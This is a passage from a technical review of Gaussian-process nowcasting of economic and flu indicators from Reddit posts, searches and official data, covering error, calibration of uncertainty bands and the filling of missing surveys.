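The 2021 study used the model described earlier, which multiplies the content and sentiment kernels within each topic and adds the products across topics. Pokhriyal and colleagues called it a group-additive Gaussian process. They replaced doc2vec with the newer Sentence-BERT embeddings.

The researchers chose the number of topics using three criteria: the Bayesian information criterion, which is the fit to the training data minus a penalty for each hyperparameter; log loss on the test data; and an interpretability score, which was higher if topics shared few words. Two topics scored best on all three, and that version had an RMSE of 5.49 points at 28 days.

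This RMSE is only 0.03 points below that of the simpler 2020 model. It is the lowest of the 12 reported versions, which used one to 18 topics and had an average RMSE of 5.73. Choosing this version partly by its test results could have made its error look too low, but the first selection criterion used only training data and would have led to the same choice.

They compared the model with three linear ones that followed earlier studies, all applied to the same Reddit data.

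| Model | RMSE | Detrended correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Group-additive Gaussian process | 5.49 | 0.78 |
| Linear, text content | 5.86 | 0.79 |
| Linear, past values and online features | 6.20 | 0.77 |
| Linear, ratio of positive to negative sentiment | 6.79 | 0.48 |

The detrended correlation measures whether two series move together after their trends are removed. Pokhriyal and colleagues describe their Gaussian process model as consistently better on both this measure and RMSE, but the linear model of text content had a slightly higher correlation. The linear model's RMSE was 7% higher, a small difference for a test covering about seven years. Most of the improvement over the sentiment model therefore came from using the content of the posts, and much less came from replacing the linear model with a Gaussian process.

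The model with past values should have been the most accurate. An autoregression can put all its weight on the latest reading and none on the online features, which would have given an RMSE near 3.7. Its error of 6.20 suggests that it was fitted badly or that the online features made its predictions worse.

Results with Google searches instead of Reddit posts support the same conclusion. For these, the study grouped its 15 spending categories into durable goods, non-durable goods and services. On monthly data, the Gaussian process had an RMSE of 6.29 points, compared with 24.16 for the model with past values and 23.14 for the content model. The errors of these last two models are nearly three times the index's standard deviation of 8.3 points from March 2012 to August 2019, so beating them is weak evidence that a method predicts well.

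Three topics recurred over the years, which Pokhriyal and colleagues labelled jobs, finance and the economy. Jobs and the economy contributed most to the nowcasts from about 2011 to 2014, and lending and finance became prominent from 2015. But the words that defined the finance topic included "payday", "lenders", "instant", "faxing", "hassle" and "unsecured", which read more like advertisements for payday loans than a discussion of household finances. The data cleaning was meant to remove such advertisements.

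The same topic accounted for a burst of uncertainty just before 2016. The 2020 model was also wrong at the beginning of 2016, and Pokhriyal and colleagues thought changes in Reddit's policies were probably the cause. In 2015 Reddit had started openly suspending accounts instead of hiding some users' posts without telling them. If that changed how many advertisements appeared, the model's estimates could have reflected a change in moderation rather than in sentiment. The model's uncertainty band was appropriately wide for that period.

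### Later work on the same problem

It is still hard to predict consumer sentiment more accurately than by repeating the last reading, even with newer tools. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes this method as a baseline for the Michigan index. From July 2014 to September 2026, a period that includes the pandemic, the baseline had an RMSE of 4.20 points. Four machine-learning models that used economic data and embeddings of front-page news had RMSEs between 4.15 and 4.36.

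Lin and colleagues' own system uses a language model to simulate households that revise their views when the news affects them. It had an RMSE of 3.69, but they set some of its parameters using data up to December 2022, so the next 45 months are a stricter test. In those months its RMSE was 3.99, compared with 4.27 for repeating the last reading and 4.03 for an automatically chosen time-series model that used only past values of the index. The simulation's advantage was larger in the ten largest monthly moves of the whole period, when it captured 46% of the change and the best statistical baselines captured at most 8%. News may therefore be most useful in the few months when the last reading is badly out of date.

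Other researchers have studied different indicators. *Learning Inflation Narratives from Reddit* (2026) uses small language models to turn posts into a monthly inflation score, and compares it with consumer prices and with the inflation expectations in the Michigan survey. *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (2025) reports gains ranging from 5 percentage points for youth unemployment to 13 for food price inflation. Neither result is direct evidence of whether the Dartmouth models work.

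### Did the bands contain the truth?

Pokhriyal and colleagues describe the uncertainty from their model as calibrated. Neither study reports coverage, but both give the average predictive variance alongside the RMSE, and the two figures together imply a rough coverage. If the errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero, and both their typical size and the width of the band are constant, then

coverage of a 95% band = 2Φ(1.96 × stated standard deviation / RMSE) − 1

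where Φ is again the standard normal's cumulative distribution. For monthly data at one month, the average variance was 17.00, so the stated standard deviation was 4.12 points. The RMSE was 5.70. The ratio is 0.72, and

2Φ(1.96 × 0.72) − 1 ≈ 0.84

The 95% band would therefore have contained about 84% of the readings. On daily data, the average variance was 4.39 and the RMSE 5.52, so the predicted standard deviation was 0.38 times the RMSE, and the band would have contained about 54% of the readings. The daily band extended 4.1 points either side of the nowcast, but it needed to extend about 10.8 points to contain 95% of the readings.

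| Test (2020 study) | RMSE | Average variance | Implied coverage of 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1 month ahead | 5.70 | 17.00 | 84% |
| Monthly, 5 months ahead | 6.90 | 21.30 | 81% |
| 7-day averages, 28 days ahead | 7.30 | 14.19 | 69% |
| 14-day averages, 28 days ahead | 6.32 | 7.60 | 61% |
| 28-day averages, 28 days ahead | 5.52 | 4.39 | 54% |
| 28-day averages, 168 days ahead | 7.79 | 5.63 | 45% |
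| Sentiment only, daily data | 9.26 | 44.04 | 84% |
| Content only, daily data | 5.58 | 4.29 | 53% |

More averaging made the model overconfident. Moving from 7-day to 28-day averages reduced the RMSE by 24% but the predicted standard deviation by 44%. Overlapping averages are a likely cause, because they make the daily data look much less noisy than they are. Similarly, using content instead of sentiment reduced the error by 40% but the predicted standard deviation by 69%. The sentiment model was inaccurate, but its uncertainty band reflected its error much better.

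These calculations use averages and assume Gaussian errors, for which the RMSE is 1.25 times the mean absolute error. The published figures give ratios of 1.23 for the monthly data and 1.30 for the daily data, which are close enough. Chance matters more for the monthly result. With 90 independent errors, the 95% interval for the RMSE runs from about 4.9 to 6.5 points, which corresponds to coverage between roughly 90% and 78%. The monthly band was therefore probably too narrow, but perhaps not by much. Chance can't plausibly explain why the daily band's coverage is so far below 95%.

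The most doubtful assumption is that the band had a constant width. The variance averaged 4.39, but the band could have been wide when the model made large errors and narrow when it made small ones, which would give it better coverage than the calculation suggests. The log loss in the 2021 study tests this, because it compares each error with the variance stated for the same date.

For the model with two topics, the log loss was 5.67. A constant band of the right width for an RMSE of 5.49 would have had a log loss of

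½ log(2π × 5.49²) + ½ ≈ 3.12

On a typical date, that constant band would have given the outcome about 13 times as much probability density as the model did. A constant band at the model's own average variance of 5.02 would have had a log loss of

½ log(2π × 5.02) + 5.49²/(2 × 5.02) ≈ 4.73

The actual log loss was worse than this too. Varying the band's width therefore made the log loss worse overall, and some of the large errors must have come when the band was narrow. A log loss of 5.67 with this average variance implies that the average ratio of squared error to stated variance, which should be about 1, was at least 7.9.

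### More topics, narrower bands

The 2021 study also reports what happened as the number of topics increased. The last column applies the same coverage calculation.

| Topics | RMSE | Average variance | Log loss | Implied coverage of 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91 | 6.29 | 5.79 | 59% |
| 2 | 5.49 | 5.02 | 5.67 | 58% |
| 4 | 5.82 | 3.80 | 6.96 | 49% |
| 8 | 5.80 | 3.19 | 7.57 | 45% |
| 18 | 5.99 | 2.90 | 8.65 | 42% |

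Going from two topics to 18 raised the number of hyperparameters from 7 to 55. The fit to the training data improved at every step and the average variance fell by 42%, but the RMSE rose slightly. Pokhriyal and colleagues write that the more complex models were probably overfitting and attached more certainty to erroneous predictions. They were right to use the log loss to reject those models. But the model they accepted still had a log loss far above 3.12, so they had chosen the least overconfident of the larger models without showing that its band was calibrated.

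### Unemployment claims

The same method gave much better bands for unemployment insurance claims, the number of people who apply for benefits each week. Claims are counted from administrative records, so they have no sampling error. Pokhriyal and colleagues used weekly values from 2011 to 2017, a period without a recession, with a two-year training window. This time a single topic did best, and its most common words were about job applications and interviews.

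The RMSE was 16.61, presumably in thousands of claims. The average variance was 196.83, which gives a stated standard deviation of 14.0 and implies that a 95% band covered about 90% of outcomes. The log loss of 4.28 is consistent with this, since a constant band of the right width would have had 4.23. The close match also suggests that the large gap for consumer sentiment came from a fault in those bands, not from the way the study calculated log loss.

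Adding topics also made these bands less reliable. With eight topics, the average variance fell to 123.55 while the RMSE rose to 19.56, so the implied coverage dropped to 73%.

However, a good band did not make the nowcasts competitive.

| Model | RMSE, Reddit | RMSE, Google searches |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 16.61 | 32.71 |
| Linear, past values and online features | 12.83 | 12.73 |
| Linear, text content | 24.74 | 33.95 |
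| Linear, sentiment ratio | 30.40 | not tested |

The linear model with past values predicted best with both Reddit and Google data. Its errors were almost identical with the two sources, which suggests that its accuracy came mostly from past claims and very little from the online data. Pokhriyal and colleagues attribute its advantage to the lack of a time component in their own model, the Gaussian process. With Google searches for jobs and welfare, the Gaussian process overestimated claims for a year from July 2014. They suggest this happened because people with jobs also make such searches.

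*Blending search queries with social media data to improve forecasts* (2021) tests more directly what online data add, by comparing models of US unemployment claims with and without them. Over four overlapping periods between 2010 and 2020, adding Twitter data changed the nowcast error by less than 1% in each period and increased it in three. Adding Google searches reduced the error by between 8% and 25% in three periods and increased it by about 13% in the other.

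## Can the model stand in for a survey that is not held?

If a model could estimate an indicator accurately between surveys, with a calibrated uncertainty band, an agency could hold fewer surveys. Pokhriyal and colleagues tested this in both their studies by hiding parts of the Michigan index and estimating them from Reddit posts. The errors grew as the surveys became rarer, but the bands did not widen, partly because the procedure treated its own estimates as survey data.

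### Hiding surveys and filling them in

Pokhriyal and colleagues kept the first two years of the daily index complete, then hid every second 28-day block. They filled each block one day at a time. They fitted the model to the previous 730 days, estimated the first hidden day from that day's posts, and treated the estimate as a survey value when they refitted the model, including its hyperparameters, for the next day. They repeated the test with two, three and four hidden blocks between surveys. With four hidden blocks, about four-fifths of the values in the training window were the model's own estimates.

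The table shows the results, with the coverage that the RMSE and average variance imply under the same assumptions as before. For surveys every second month, the stated standard deviation is √0.75, or 0.87 points, and

2Φ(1.96 × 0.87 / 4.03) − 1 ≈ 0.33

| Survey held | RMSE, 2020 study | Average variance, 2020 study | Implied coverage of 95% band | RMSE, 2021 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2nd month | 4.03 | 0.75 | 33% | 4.65 |
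| Every 3rd month | 5.51 | 0.63 | 22% | 5.56 |
| Every 4th month | 7.24 | 0.84 | 20% | 7.69 |
| Every 5th month | 7.45 | 0.46 | 14% | 7.43 |
| Every 6th month | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8.70 |

From the first row to the fourth, the RMSE in the 2020 study rose by 85% and the average variance fell by 39%, though not steadily. The test period contains only about 19 gaps at the lowest frequency, so the small difference between the last two RMSEs could easily be due to chance.

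In their 2021 study, Pokhriyal and colleagues repeated the test with the group-additive model, and its errors were about the same or larger. They published no variances for this version, so its coverage is unknown. Their table labels its rows as one to five "gap months", but their text calls the same numbers the interval between surveys. The table's heading must be right, because an interval of one month would mean a survey every month, with no gap to fill.

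The RMSE of 4.03 is not directly comparable with the 5.52 that the same model had at a prediction step of 28 days, because here the 28-day averages overlap with the visible data. Across a single hidden block, they share an average of 48% of their interviews with the last visible value. Carrying the last visible value forward also benefits from this overlap. Its earlier errors at one and two months imply an RMSE of about 2.7 points with surveys every second month and 3.7 with surveys every third, if its squared error grows evenly within each month. Both are well below the Reddit model's errors.

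The averaging also makes the saving in interviews look larger than it was. The studies describe smoothing the daily index before hiding blocks. If the researchers worked in that order, the 28 visible averages in each 56-day cycle draw on interviews from 55 days, whereas an agency that skipped every second month would have interviews from only 28.

The stated variances were too small to cover even sampling error. An exact estimate of the indicator would still not predict the errors in the hidden interviews. With a sampling variance of 2.9 for a full month, those errors alone would contribute about 1.5 to the average variance with one hidden block and about 2.5 with four, but the stated figures were 0.75 and 0.46.

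### Why an invented reading narrows the band

An invented reading is a value that no survey measured but that enters the calculation as if one had. If it equals the model's own estimate, it leaves the estimates unchanged but shrinks the variance, which should also stay the same because the reading contains no new information.

The proof uses the posterior from the real readings. Call its mean at date t μ(t), its variance v(t), and its covariance between dates t and u c(t, u). This posterior is itself a Gaussian process, so it can serve as the prior for one more reading. If that reading has the value z, date u and noise variance τ², the usual formulas give

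new mean at t = μ(t) + c(t, u) / (v(u) + τ²) × (z − μ(u))

new variance at t = v(t) − c(t, u)² / (v(u) + τ²)

An invented reading has z = μ(u), so the last bracket in the first formula is zero and the mean stays the same at every date. The second formula does not contain z, so the variance falls by the same amount as it would after a real survey, at every date whose covariance with u is not zero. Each further invented reading in the gap, placed on the unchanged mean, lowers the variance again. This holds for any kernel, including one that compares online features instead of dates, as long as the hyperparameters are fixed.

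In the earlier worked example, surveys at months 0 and 2 gave readings of 96 and 88. The estimate for month 3 was 87.6, with a variance of 37.2, and the estimate for month 4 was 88.2, with a variance of 74.0. The posterior covariance between the two months is 39.7. Suppose an analyst enters 87.6 as a survey reading for month 3. The estimate for month 4 is still 88.2, but

new variance at month 4 = 74.0 − 39.7² / (37.2 + 4) ≈ 35.8

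The standard deviation falls from 8.6 to 6.0, and the 95% band shrinks from ±16.9 points to ±11.7. If the model is otherwise correct, the narrower band contains the indicator 83% of the time. The effect is larger at month 3 itself, where the standard deviation falls from 6.1 to 1.9, which is also its value on the date of a real survey.

The error in the band grows as the gap lengthens. If the analyst invents a reading every month, the stated standard deviation one month ahead stays at about 6.0. The correct figure rises to 10.0 by month 8, when the analyst's 95% band has only 76% coverage. The Reddit experiment used an invented reading every day, so each new estimate had a supposed survey value from the day before, when the posts were almost identical. Even in the fourth month without a survey, its stated variance was therefore close to that of a one-day-ahead estimate.

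The proof suggests that accuracy fell in long gaps mainly because the real surveys were fewer and older. Pokhriyal and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the model's reliance on its own estimates. With fixed hyperparameters, however, removing those estimates from the training data would have left the model's output almost unchanged (not exactly, because real readings eventually drop out of the training window).

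Refitting the hyperparameters to data that include invented readings also makes the model's uncertainty bands too narrow. Suppose the length scale and the ratio of noise variance to signal variance stay fixed, and only the overall scale of the variances is refitted. The most likely scale is then proportional to the average squared one-step-ahead error, with each error measured relative to its expected size. Invented readings have errors of zero because they lie exactly on the model's own prediction. If half of the values are invented, the fitted standard deviations shrink to √(1/2), or 71%, of their proper size, which alone would reduce the coverage of a 95% band to 83%. If four-fifths are invented, they shrink to √(1/5), or 45%, and coverage would fall to 62%. The published variances do not follow this rule closely, probably because the program also refitted the length scale and the noise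 ratio.

### How to treat a missing survey

The simplest correct treatment is to leave the missing dates out. Gaussian process regression does not need evenly spaced readings, so the modeller can fit the hyperparameters to the real readings alone and then estimate every date in the gap. In the example, this gives the original standard deviation of 8.6 at month 4.

Some later calculations, such as a quarterly average or a program that rejects blanks, need a complete series. The modeller then has to carry the uncertainty in the filled values through to the result. One way is multiple imputation, which means drawing many possible sets of missing readings from the posterior, including survey error, and running the later calculation on each set. The total variance is the average variance within the runs plus the variance of the estimates between runs.

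Applied to month 3 of the example, the possible readings have a variance of 37.2 + 4 = 41.2. Each extra point in the month 3 reading raises the estimate for month 4 by 39.7/41.2, or 0.96 points, so

variance between runs = 0.96² × 41.2 ≈ 38.2

total variance = 35.8 + 38.2 = 74.0

This equals the variance from the real readings alone. With a single invented reading, the variance included only the first part. For a gap of several months, the modeller has to draw the missing readings jointly, because when one month is higher than expected, its neighbours usually are too.

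### Choosing a survey schedule

The width of the band depends on the survey dates and not on the answers, so an agency can choose a width and then find the schedule that achieves it. The band is widest just before a new survey. The next table gives its half-width at that moment for the example's hyperparameters, after a long run of evenly spaced surveys. The last two columns add one online signal for the current date, whose independent error has a standard deviation of 12 or 6 points.

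| Time between surveys | No online signal | Signal error of 12 points | Signal error of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | ±7.5 | ±7.2 | ±6.3 |
| 1 month | ±11.7 | ±10.5 | ±8.3 |
| 2 months | ±16.9 | ±13.7 | ±9.6 |
| 3 months | ±18.8 | ±14.7 | ±10.0 |

Whether the agency can hold fewer surveys depends on the quality of the online signal. If it wants a band no wider than plus or minus 10 points, a monthly survey is too infrequent without online data, or with the weaker signal. With the better signal, one survey every three months is just enough.

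The same calculation can show how to schedule a fixed number of interviews. Splitting each monthly survey into two half-size surveys a fortnight apart would double the noise variance of each reading, from 4 to 8, if all the noise is sampling error. The widest band would still narrow from plus or minus 11.7 to plus or minus 8.4. Doubling the size of the monthly survey would cost twice as much and narrow the band only to plus or minus 11.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from movement since the last survey.

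Such a plan assumes that the kernel and hyperparameters are correct and will stay correct. It also assumes that the signal's error is independent of the survey's and does not grow once surveys become rare. With fewer surveys, the agency would have fewer chances to find out if any of these assumptions was wrong. In the earlier calculation, it took 79 readings to distinguish a band with 84% coverage from a calibrated one, and a quarterly survey would need almost 20 years to collect that many.

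An agency cannot use a model with only online features to schedule surveys in advance, because the model's variance depends on posts that nobody has written yet. The agency could instead hold a survey whenever the predicted standard deviation passes a limit. However, without a time kernel, the standard deviation may stay below that limit as long as new posts resemble earlier ones. In the 2020 Reddit study, lengthening the prediction step from 28 to 168 days raised the RMSE by 41% but the predicted standard deviation only from 2.1 to 2.4 points. With a limit of 2.5 points, the agency would usually have gone more than five months without a survey.

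### The missing survey of October 2025

The US household survey missed October 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, the shutdown stopped all work on the survey from 1 October to 12 November. Interviewers collected no data for October, then or later, so BLS has published no unemployment rate for that month, and its tables show a dash. Mutikani (2025), in *Delayed US employment, CPI reports are due this week, with many gaps*, called it the first gap in the series.

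BLS's seasonal adjustment can handle a missing month, so the agency left the month blank, averaged the other 11 months for the 2025 annual figure, and published no estimate for the fourth quarter.

The gap also made the November reading less precise. The survey normally interviews three-quarters of its households in two successive months and uses the changes in their answers to improve the estimate. For November, BLS had to use changes since September, and only half of the sample overlapped between those two months. The response rate also fell to 64.0%, the lowest on record. A change in the unemployment rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 90% level, up from 0.21 in September. Lower response, the change in weighting and the two-month comparison multiplied the standard error by 1.04, 1.06 and 1.12 respectively, or by 1.23 in all.

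The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimated the unemployment rate for October using a model that is not a Gaussian process but has the same purpose. *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model combines 13 measures, including Google searches about unemployment, online job postings and claims for unemployment insurance. From these it estimates the rates at which people lose and find jobs, converts them into a predicted change in unemployment, and adds that change to the previous month's official rate.

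In October the previous month's official rate was missing too, because the shutdown had delayed the September figure until 20 November. The bank started from its own September estimate instead and warned, Reuters reported, that this could compound errors the longer the shutdown lasted. The Reddit experiment had the same kind of feedback, but the bank widened its margins to allow for it. MNI's *US LABOR MARKET* gives the bank's average margin of error as 0.09 points in normal times, 0.09 to 0.12 for the first three months without federal data, and up to 0.18 for three to six months. These margins are probably typical misses rather than 90% or 95% bands, since sampling error alone can move the official rate by 0.21 points from one month to the next.

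The October estimates changed as more information arrived.

| Source | Unemployment rate, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chicago Fed, late October | 4.35% |
| Chicago Fed, 6 November | 4.36% |
| Chicago Fed, 4 December | 4.46% |
| Econbrowser, assumed value | 4.5% |

The second figure comes from *US unemployment rate rounds up to 4.4% in October, Chicago Fed estimates* (Burns, 2025), and the third from *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (investingLive, 2025). The increase of 0.10 points between them is about as large as the bank's stated margin. The starting point probably explains much of the increase, because any error in an estimate used as a starting point carries over in full to the next estimate. The bank had put September at 4.35%, and the official rate turned out to be 4.4%, which could have been anything from 4.35% to 4.45% before rounding.

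The last figure is an assumption. Econbrowser's *A Conjectured Sahm Index for November [corrected]* calculates a recession indicator from three-month averages of the unemployment rate, which required an October value. Using 4.35% for October instead would have lowered the November average by 0.05 points.

Nobody can check these estimates, and the shutdown itself may have changed the unemployment rate. Burns quotes the bank's warning that as many as 750,000 federal workers, up to 0.4% of the labour force, were on furlough in the survey week, and that its estimate would probably reflect this only in part. If the survey had counted all of them as unemployed, the rate could have been about 0.4 percentage points higher, several times the stated margin. An error band based on ordinary months does not allow for an event that both stops the survey and makes the indicator jump.

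The bank's tests do not show how well its model works when a survey is not held either. Brave and colleagues found its intervals well calibrated between 2018 and March 2026, but they excluded the fourth quarter of 2025. The full model had an RMSE of 0.24 points. When they removed economists' consensus forecast, official data on hiring and layoffs, and unemployment insurance claims, the RMSE rose to 0.98, compared with 1.13 for carrying the last rate forward. The pandemic dominates these figures, but they suggest that the online and private data were a weak replacement for official statistics. Brave and colleagues describe such data as complements to official statistics, not substitutes. In October 2025 the states were still reporting claims, so the model kept one of its most useful inputs.

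The shutdown also cancelled the October report on consumer prices, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland filled that gap in two ways. For its measures of typical price changes, the bank assigned the same monthly change to October and November to match the known two-month change (*Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data*, 2025). For the bank's nowcasts, *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) describes using the nowcasting model to generate an October inflation rate as an input for later months. One filled-in value in a long series does little harm to a point estimate, but an uncertainty band calculated from the filled series would be slightly too narrow unless the bank added the uncertainty of the October value.

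## How do Gaussian processes fare on other indicators and against other models?

Gaussian processes usually predict about as well as a good linear model. They have a small advantage when estimating flu rates from Google searches and a larger one when forecasting US output growth a quarter ahead. Linear models more often do better at estimating growth in the current quarter. In most of these comparisons, the choice of data and the use of past readings affect accuracy more than whether the model is linear.

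### Influenza from Google searches

A model can learn more from flu data than from consumer sentiment data, because flu readings are weekly and a similar epidemic returns almost every winter. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015) estimated the share of US doctors' patients who had flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects this figure from a network of doctors and publishes it about two weeks late. The data began in 2004, and the test covered 274 weeks in five flu seasons from 2008 to 2013. The researchers fitted the search model once per season, using only earlier seasons, so by the end of a season the newest reading it had learned from was about a year old.

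They first discarded every query whose weekly frequency had a correlation below 0.5 with the flu rate in the training data. The elastic net then chose among the rest and kept 316 queries in one season. Next they used k-means to sort the chosen queries into ten groups that rose and fell together, and gave each group its own squared exponential kernel:

k = Σᵢ sᵢ² exp(−rᵢ²/2ℓᵢ²)

Here rᵢ is the distance between two weeks, computed from only the queries in group i. Including the noise variance, the model has 21 hyperparameters, fitted to more than 200 weekly readings. A Matérn kernel did no better.

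Summing kernels over groups of queries limits the damage that a few misleading queries can do. In eight weeks around the peak of the 2012–13 season, the elastic net used as a linear model had an average error of 31.9%, compared with 14.9% for the Gaussian process. The linear model's most influential queries included "muscle building supplements" and "what is carbon monoxide". The Gaussian process gave the groups containing such queries very little influence, but its own most influential group, which had 62% of the total influence, was about "nba injury report". Basketball injuries are unrelated to flu, but people search for them in winter, so the model was partly tracking the time of year.

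The time of year doesn't help predict an epidemic that arrives out of season. In the nine peak weeks of the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic, the Gaussian process had an error of 24.7%, compared with 29.9% for the linear model.

The researchers also recomputed Google Flu Trends, Google's own system, from their data, so its errors here are not those of the public service, which failed conspicuously in 2012–13. The system added its chosen queries together and used the total as the only input to a linear model. This design was fragile. Over 21 weeks in 2011–12, a query about RSV, a different respiratory virus, accounted for about a quarter of its estimate.

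Over the five seasons, the mean absolute percentage error was 20.4% for Google Flu Trends, 11.9% for the elastic net and 10.8% for the Gaussian process. Lampos and colleagues then used each model's nowcast as an extra input to an autoregression on the doctors' reports. The table compares the results for the four seasons from 2009 to 2013. Its first column averages the published seasonal errors, weighted by the number of weeks in each season.

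| Search model | Searches alone | With reports two weeks old | With reports one week old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| Google Flu Trends | 18.1% | 10.2% | 7.0% |
| Elastic net | 12.1% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Gaussian process | 10.8% | 7.3% | 5.7% |

With reports two weeks old, adding searches through the linear model cut the autoregression's error by 46%. Replacing the linear model with a Gaussian process cut the remaining error by only 5%, and the linear model and the Gaussian process each had the lower error in two of the four seasons. Searches did not always improve accuracy, since with reports one week old, the plain autoregression was the most accurate of the four models in 2011–12.

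The gap may be narrow partly because the researchers transformed the data first. They replaced each search and illness percentage p with log(p/(1 − p)) because this made the relation between the two nearly linear. That removed much of the curvature a Gaussian process could have captured.

The gap was wider in the peak weeks of the five seasons, which interest a health service most. With searches alone, the elastic net had an error of 15.8% and the Gaussian process 11.0%. With two-week-old reports added, the errors fell to 8.3% and 7.5%.

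Adding searches also narrowed the uncertainty bands considerably, although narrower bands are not necessarily calibrated. The autoregression treats the search nowcast as an exact input. Its error variance includes the nowcast's typical error, because the researchers fitted the autoregression to nowcasts of seasons that were not in the search model's training data. But the bands cannot widen in weeks when the Gaussian process's predictions are unusually uncertain.

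The combined model benefited from illness reports until they were four or five weeks old. After that, it did no better than a model using searches alone. The autoregression without searches became unreliable once the reports were three weeks old. Lampos and colleagues therefore suggest that searches could help where illness figures are published only monthly, which is the usual interval for a consumer survey.

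### What a doctor-reported target changes

The flu results probably overstate how well searches can nowcast a household survey. A person with a fever may search for "flu symptoms" and see a doctor in the same week, so the same illness shows up in both the search data and the flu figures. Consumer sentiment has no such shared event. Someone can become gloomy about the economy without searching for anything, and the survey will interview very few of the people who do search.

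The Michigan survey's sampling error also has a known size, whereas the error in the flu figure depends on who goes to the doctor. Lampos and colleagues point out that children and older people make most of the visits, and that a model trained on those visits has the same bias. A nowcast can therefore match the doctors' reports closely and still be wrong about how much flu there is in the population.

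Gaussian processes can also use social media posts instead of searches. In *Estimating the Population Impact of a New Pediatric Influenza Vaccination Program*, Wagner, Lampos and colleagues (2017) used the frequencies of 217 words and phrases in tweets from England to estimate weekly consultations for flu-like illness per 100,000 patients at about 100 general practices. Their Gaussian process had separate Matérn 3/2 kernels for single words, pairs of words and longer phrases. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the official rates and a mean absolute error of 2.42 consultations per 100,000.

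Those figures come from random cross-validation, so they measure how well the model fills gaps, not how well it nowcasts. Wagner and colleagues also used the model for a different purpose. They estimated flu rates in areas that had begun vaccinating schoolchildren and compared them with the rates implied by unvaccinated areas. For areas that vaccinated primary school children, they found a 17% reduction in 2014–15 (interval 2% to 30%). The model was trained on national rates, so its accuracy within a county is unknown. The interval was calculated as if the estimated flu rates were observed data, so it leaves out the Gaussian process's variance.

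### US output and inflation from official statistics

The most thorough comparison between types of model uses no online data. Hauzenberger and colleagues estimated quarterly US output growth and inflation from sets of 12, 23 or 116 monthly official and financial statistics, such as industrial production and hours worked. The data start in 1963, and the test covers the 134 quarters from the first quarter of 1990 to the second quarter of 2023. The models used only monthly data that would have been published at the time, but in their final revised form.

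The first comparison model was a linear regression whose prior shrinks most coefficients close to zero. The second was Bayesian additive regression trees, which adds up many small decision trees. Each tree splits the data at thresholds, such as whether industrial production fell by more than a certain amount. Trees can therefore represent sudden jumps, whereas a squared exponential kernel assumes gradual changes.

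The table gives errors relative to those of an autoregression on the previous four quarters, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. Every model in the table allows the error variance to change over time. The nowcasts are made at the end of the quarter being estimated, and the forecasts at the end of the quarter before. All three models use 12 predictors for output growth. For inflation, the trees use 23 and the other two models use 116.

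| Target and measure | Gaussian process | Linear | Regression trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, nowcast: absolute error | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Output growth, nowcast: CRPS | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Output growth, forecast: absolute error | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Output growth, forecast: CRPS | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Inflation, nowcast: absolute error | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Inflation, nowcast: CRPS | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
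| Inflation, forecast: absolute error | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Inflation, forecast: CRPS | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The linear model did best on every nowcast in the table, and the Gaussian process did best on every forecast. In each of the four cases, the three models rank in the same order on the point results as on the density results. For output growth, the linear model's forecasts were no better than the autoregression's, so the Gaussian process had an advantage there partly because its predictors did not make its forecasts worse.

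The table shows only a few of the many versions tested. To measure the effect of each design choice across all of them, Hauzenberger and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the CRPS on the features of each model. On average, replacing the linear function with a Gaussian process made end-of-quarter nowcasts of output growth about 11% worse and forecasts 12% to 17% better. For inflation, it made end-of-quarter nowcasts about 4% worse and forecasts 4% to 6% better. In the middle month of a quarter, however, the Gaussian process also slightly improved nowcasts of output growth.

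They suggest this is because nonlinearity matters less as more information about the quarter arrives. Industrial production for April and May directly measures part of the second quarter's output, and a weighted sum is a natural way to combine such measurements. Before the quarter begins, the model has to predict how the economy will respond to current conditions, and that response may well differ between booms and slumps.

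Other choices mattered at least as much as the shape of the function. Weighting recent months more heavily through a MIDAS curve, instead of using simple averages, lowered the CRPS of the end-of-quarter output nowcasts by about 29%. Letting the error variance change over time lowered the CRPS by roughly 2% to 5% for output growth and 1% to 6% for inflation, depending on the date of the estimate. With a changing variance, the band responds to recent surprises, unlike the band from the standard formula with fixed hyperparameters. More predictors helped the linear model in some cases, but 12 were usually enough for the Gaussian process.

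In a simulation in the same study, Hauzenberger and colleagues generated artificial data with 250 low-frequency readings in twelve settings, six of them linear. A version of the Gaussian process was the most accurate in five of the twelve. In the linear settings, its accuracy remained close to that of the linear model, so with 250 readings a modeller loses little accuracy by using a Gaussian process when the true relationship is linear.

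### What happens outside the range of past data

Each model did better in one of the two recessions in the test period. In the first quarter of 2009, the linear model extrapolated from the previous quarter's collapse and predicted too severe a fall. The Gaussian process responded less to the monthly data and was almost exactly right. In the second quarter of 2020, this weaker response hurt its nowcast. April had the highest unemployment rate and the largest fall in industrial production on record, yet the Gaussian process nowcast barely moved, while the linear nowcast dropped steeply. Excluding the pandemic improved the Gaussian process's performance relative to the linear model.

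In the earlier example, with survey readings of 72 at a sentiment score of −2.0 and 96 at 0.5, the Matérn kernel likewise returned almost to the prior mean of 90 when the score fell to −5. A linear relation is also a Gaussian process, with the kernel

k = v x x′

where v is the prior variance of the slope. This kernel extrapolates, because the covariance between two dates grows with the size of their scores. A modeller can also add the two kernels. The table keeps the noise variance at 4 and uses a slope variance of 100 for the linear kernel. In the sum, each kernel has half its original variance.

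| Kernel | Nowcast at a score of −5 | 95% band for the indicator |
|---|---|---|
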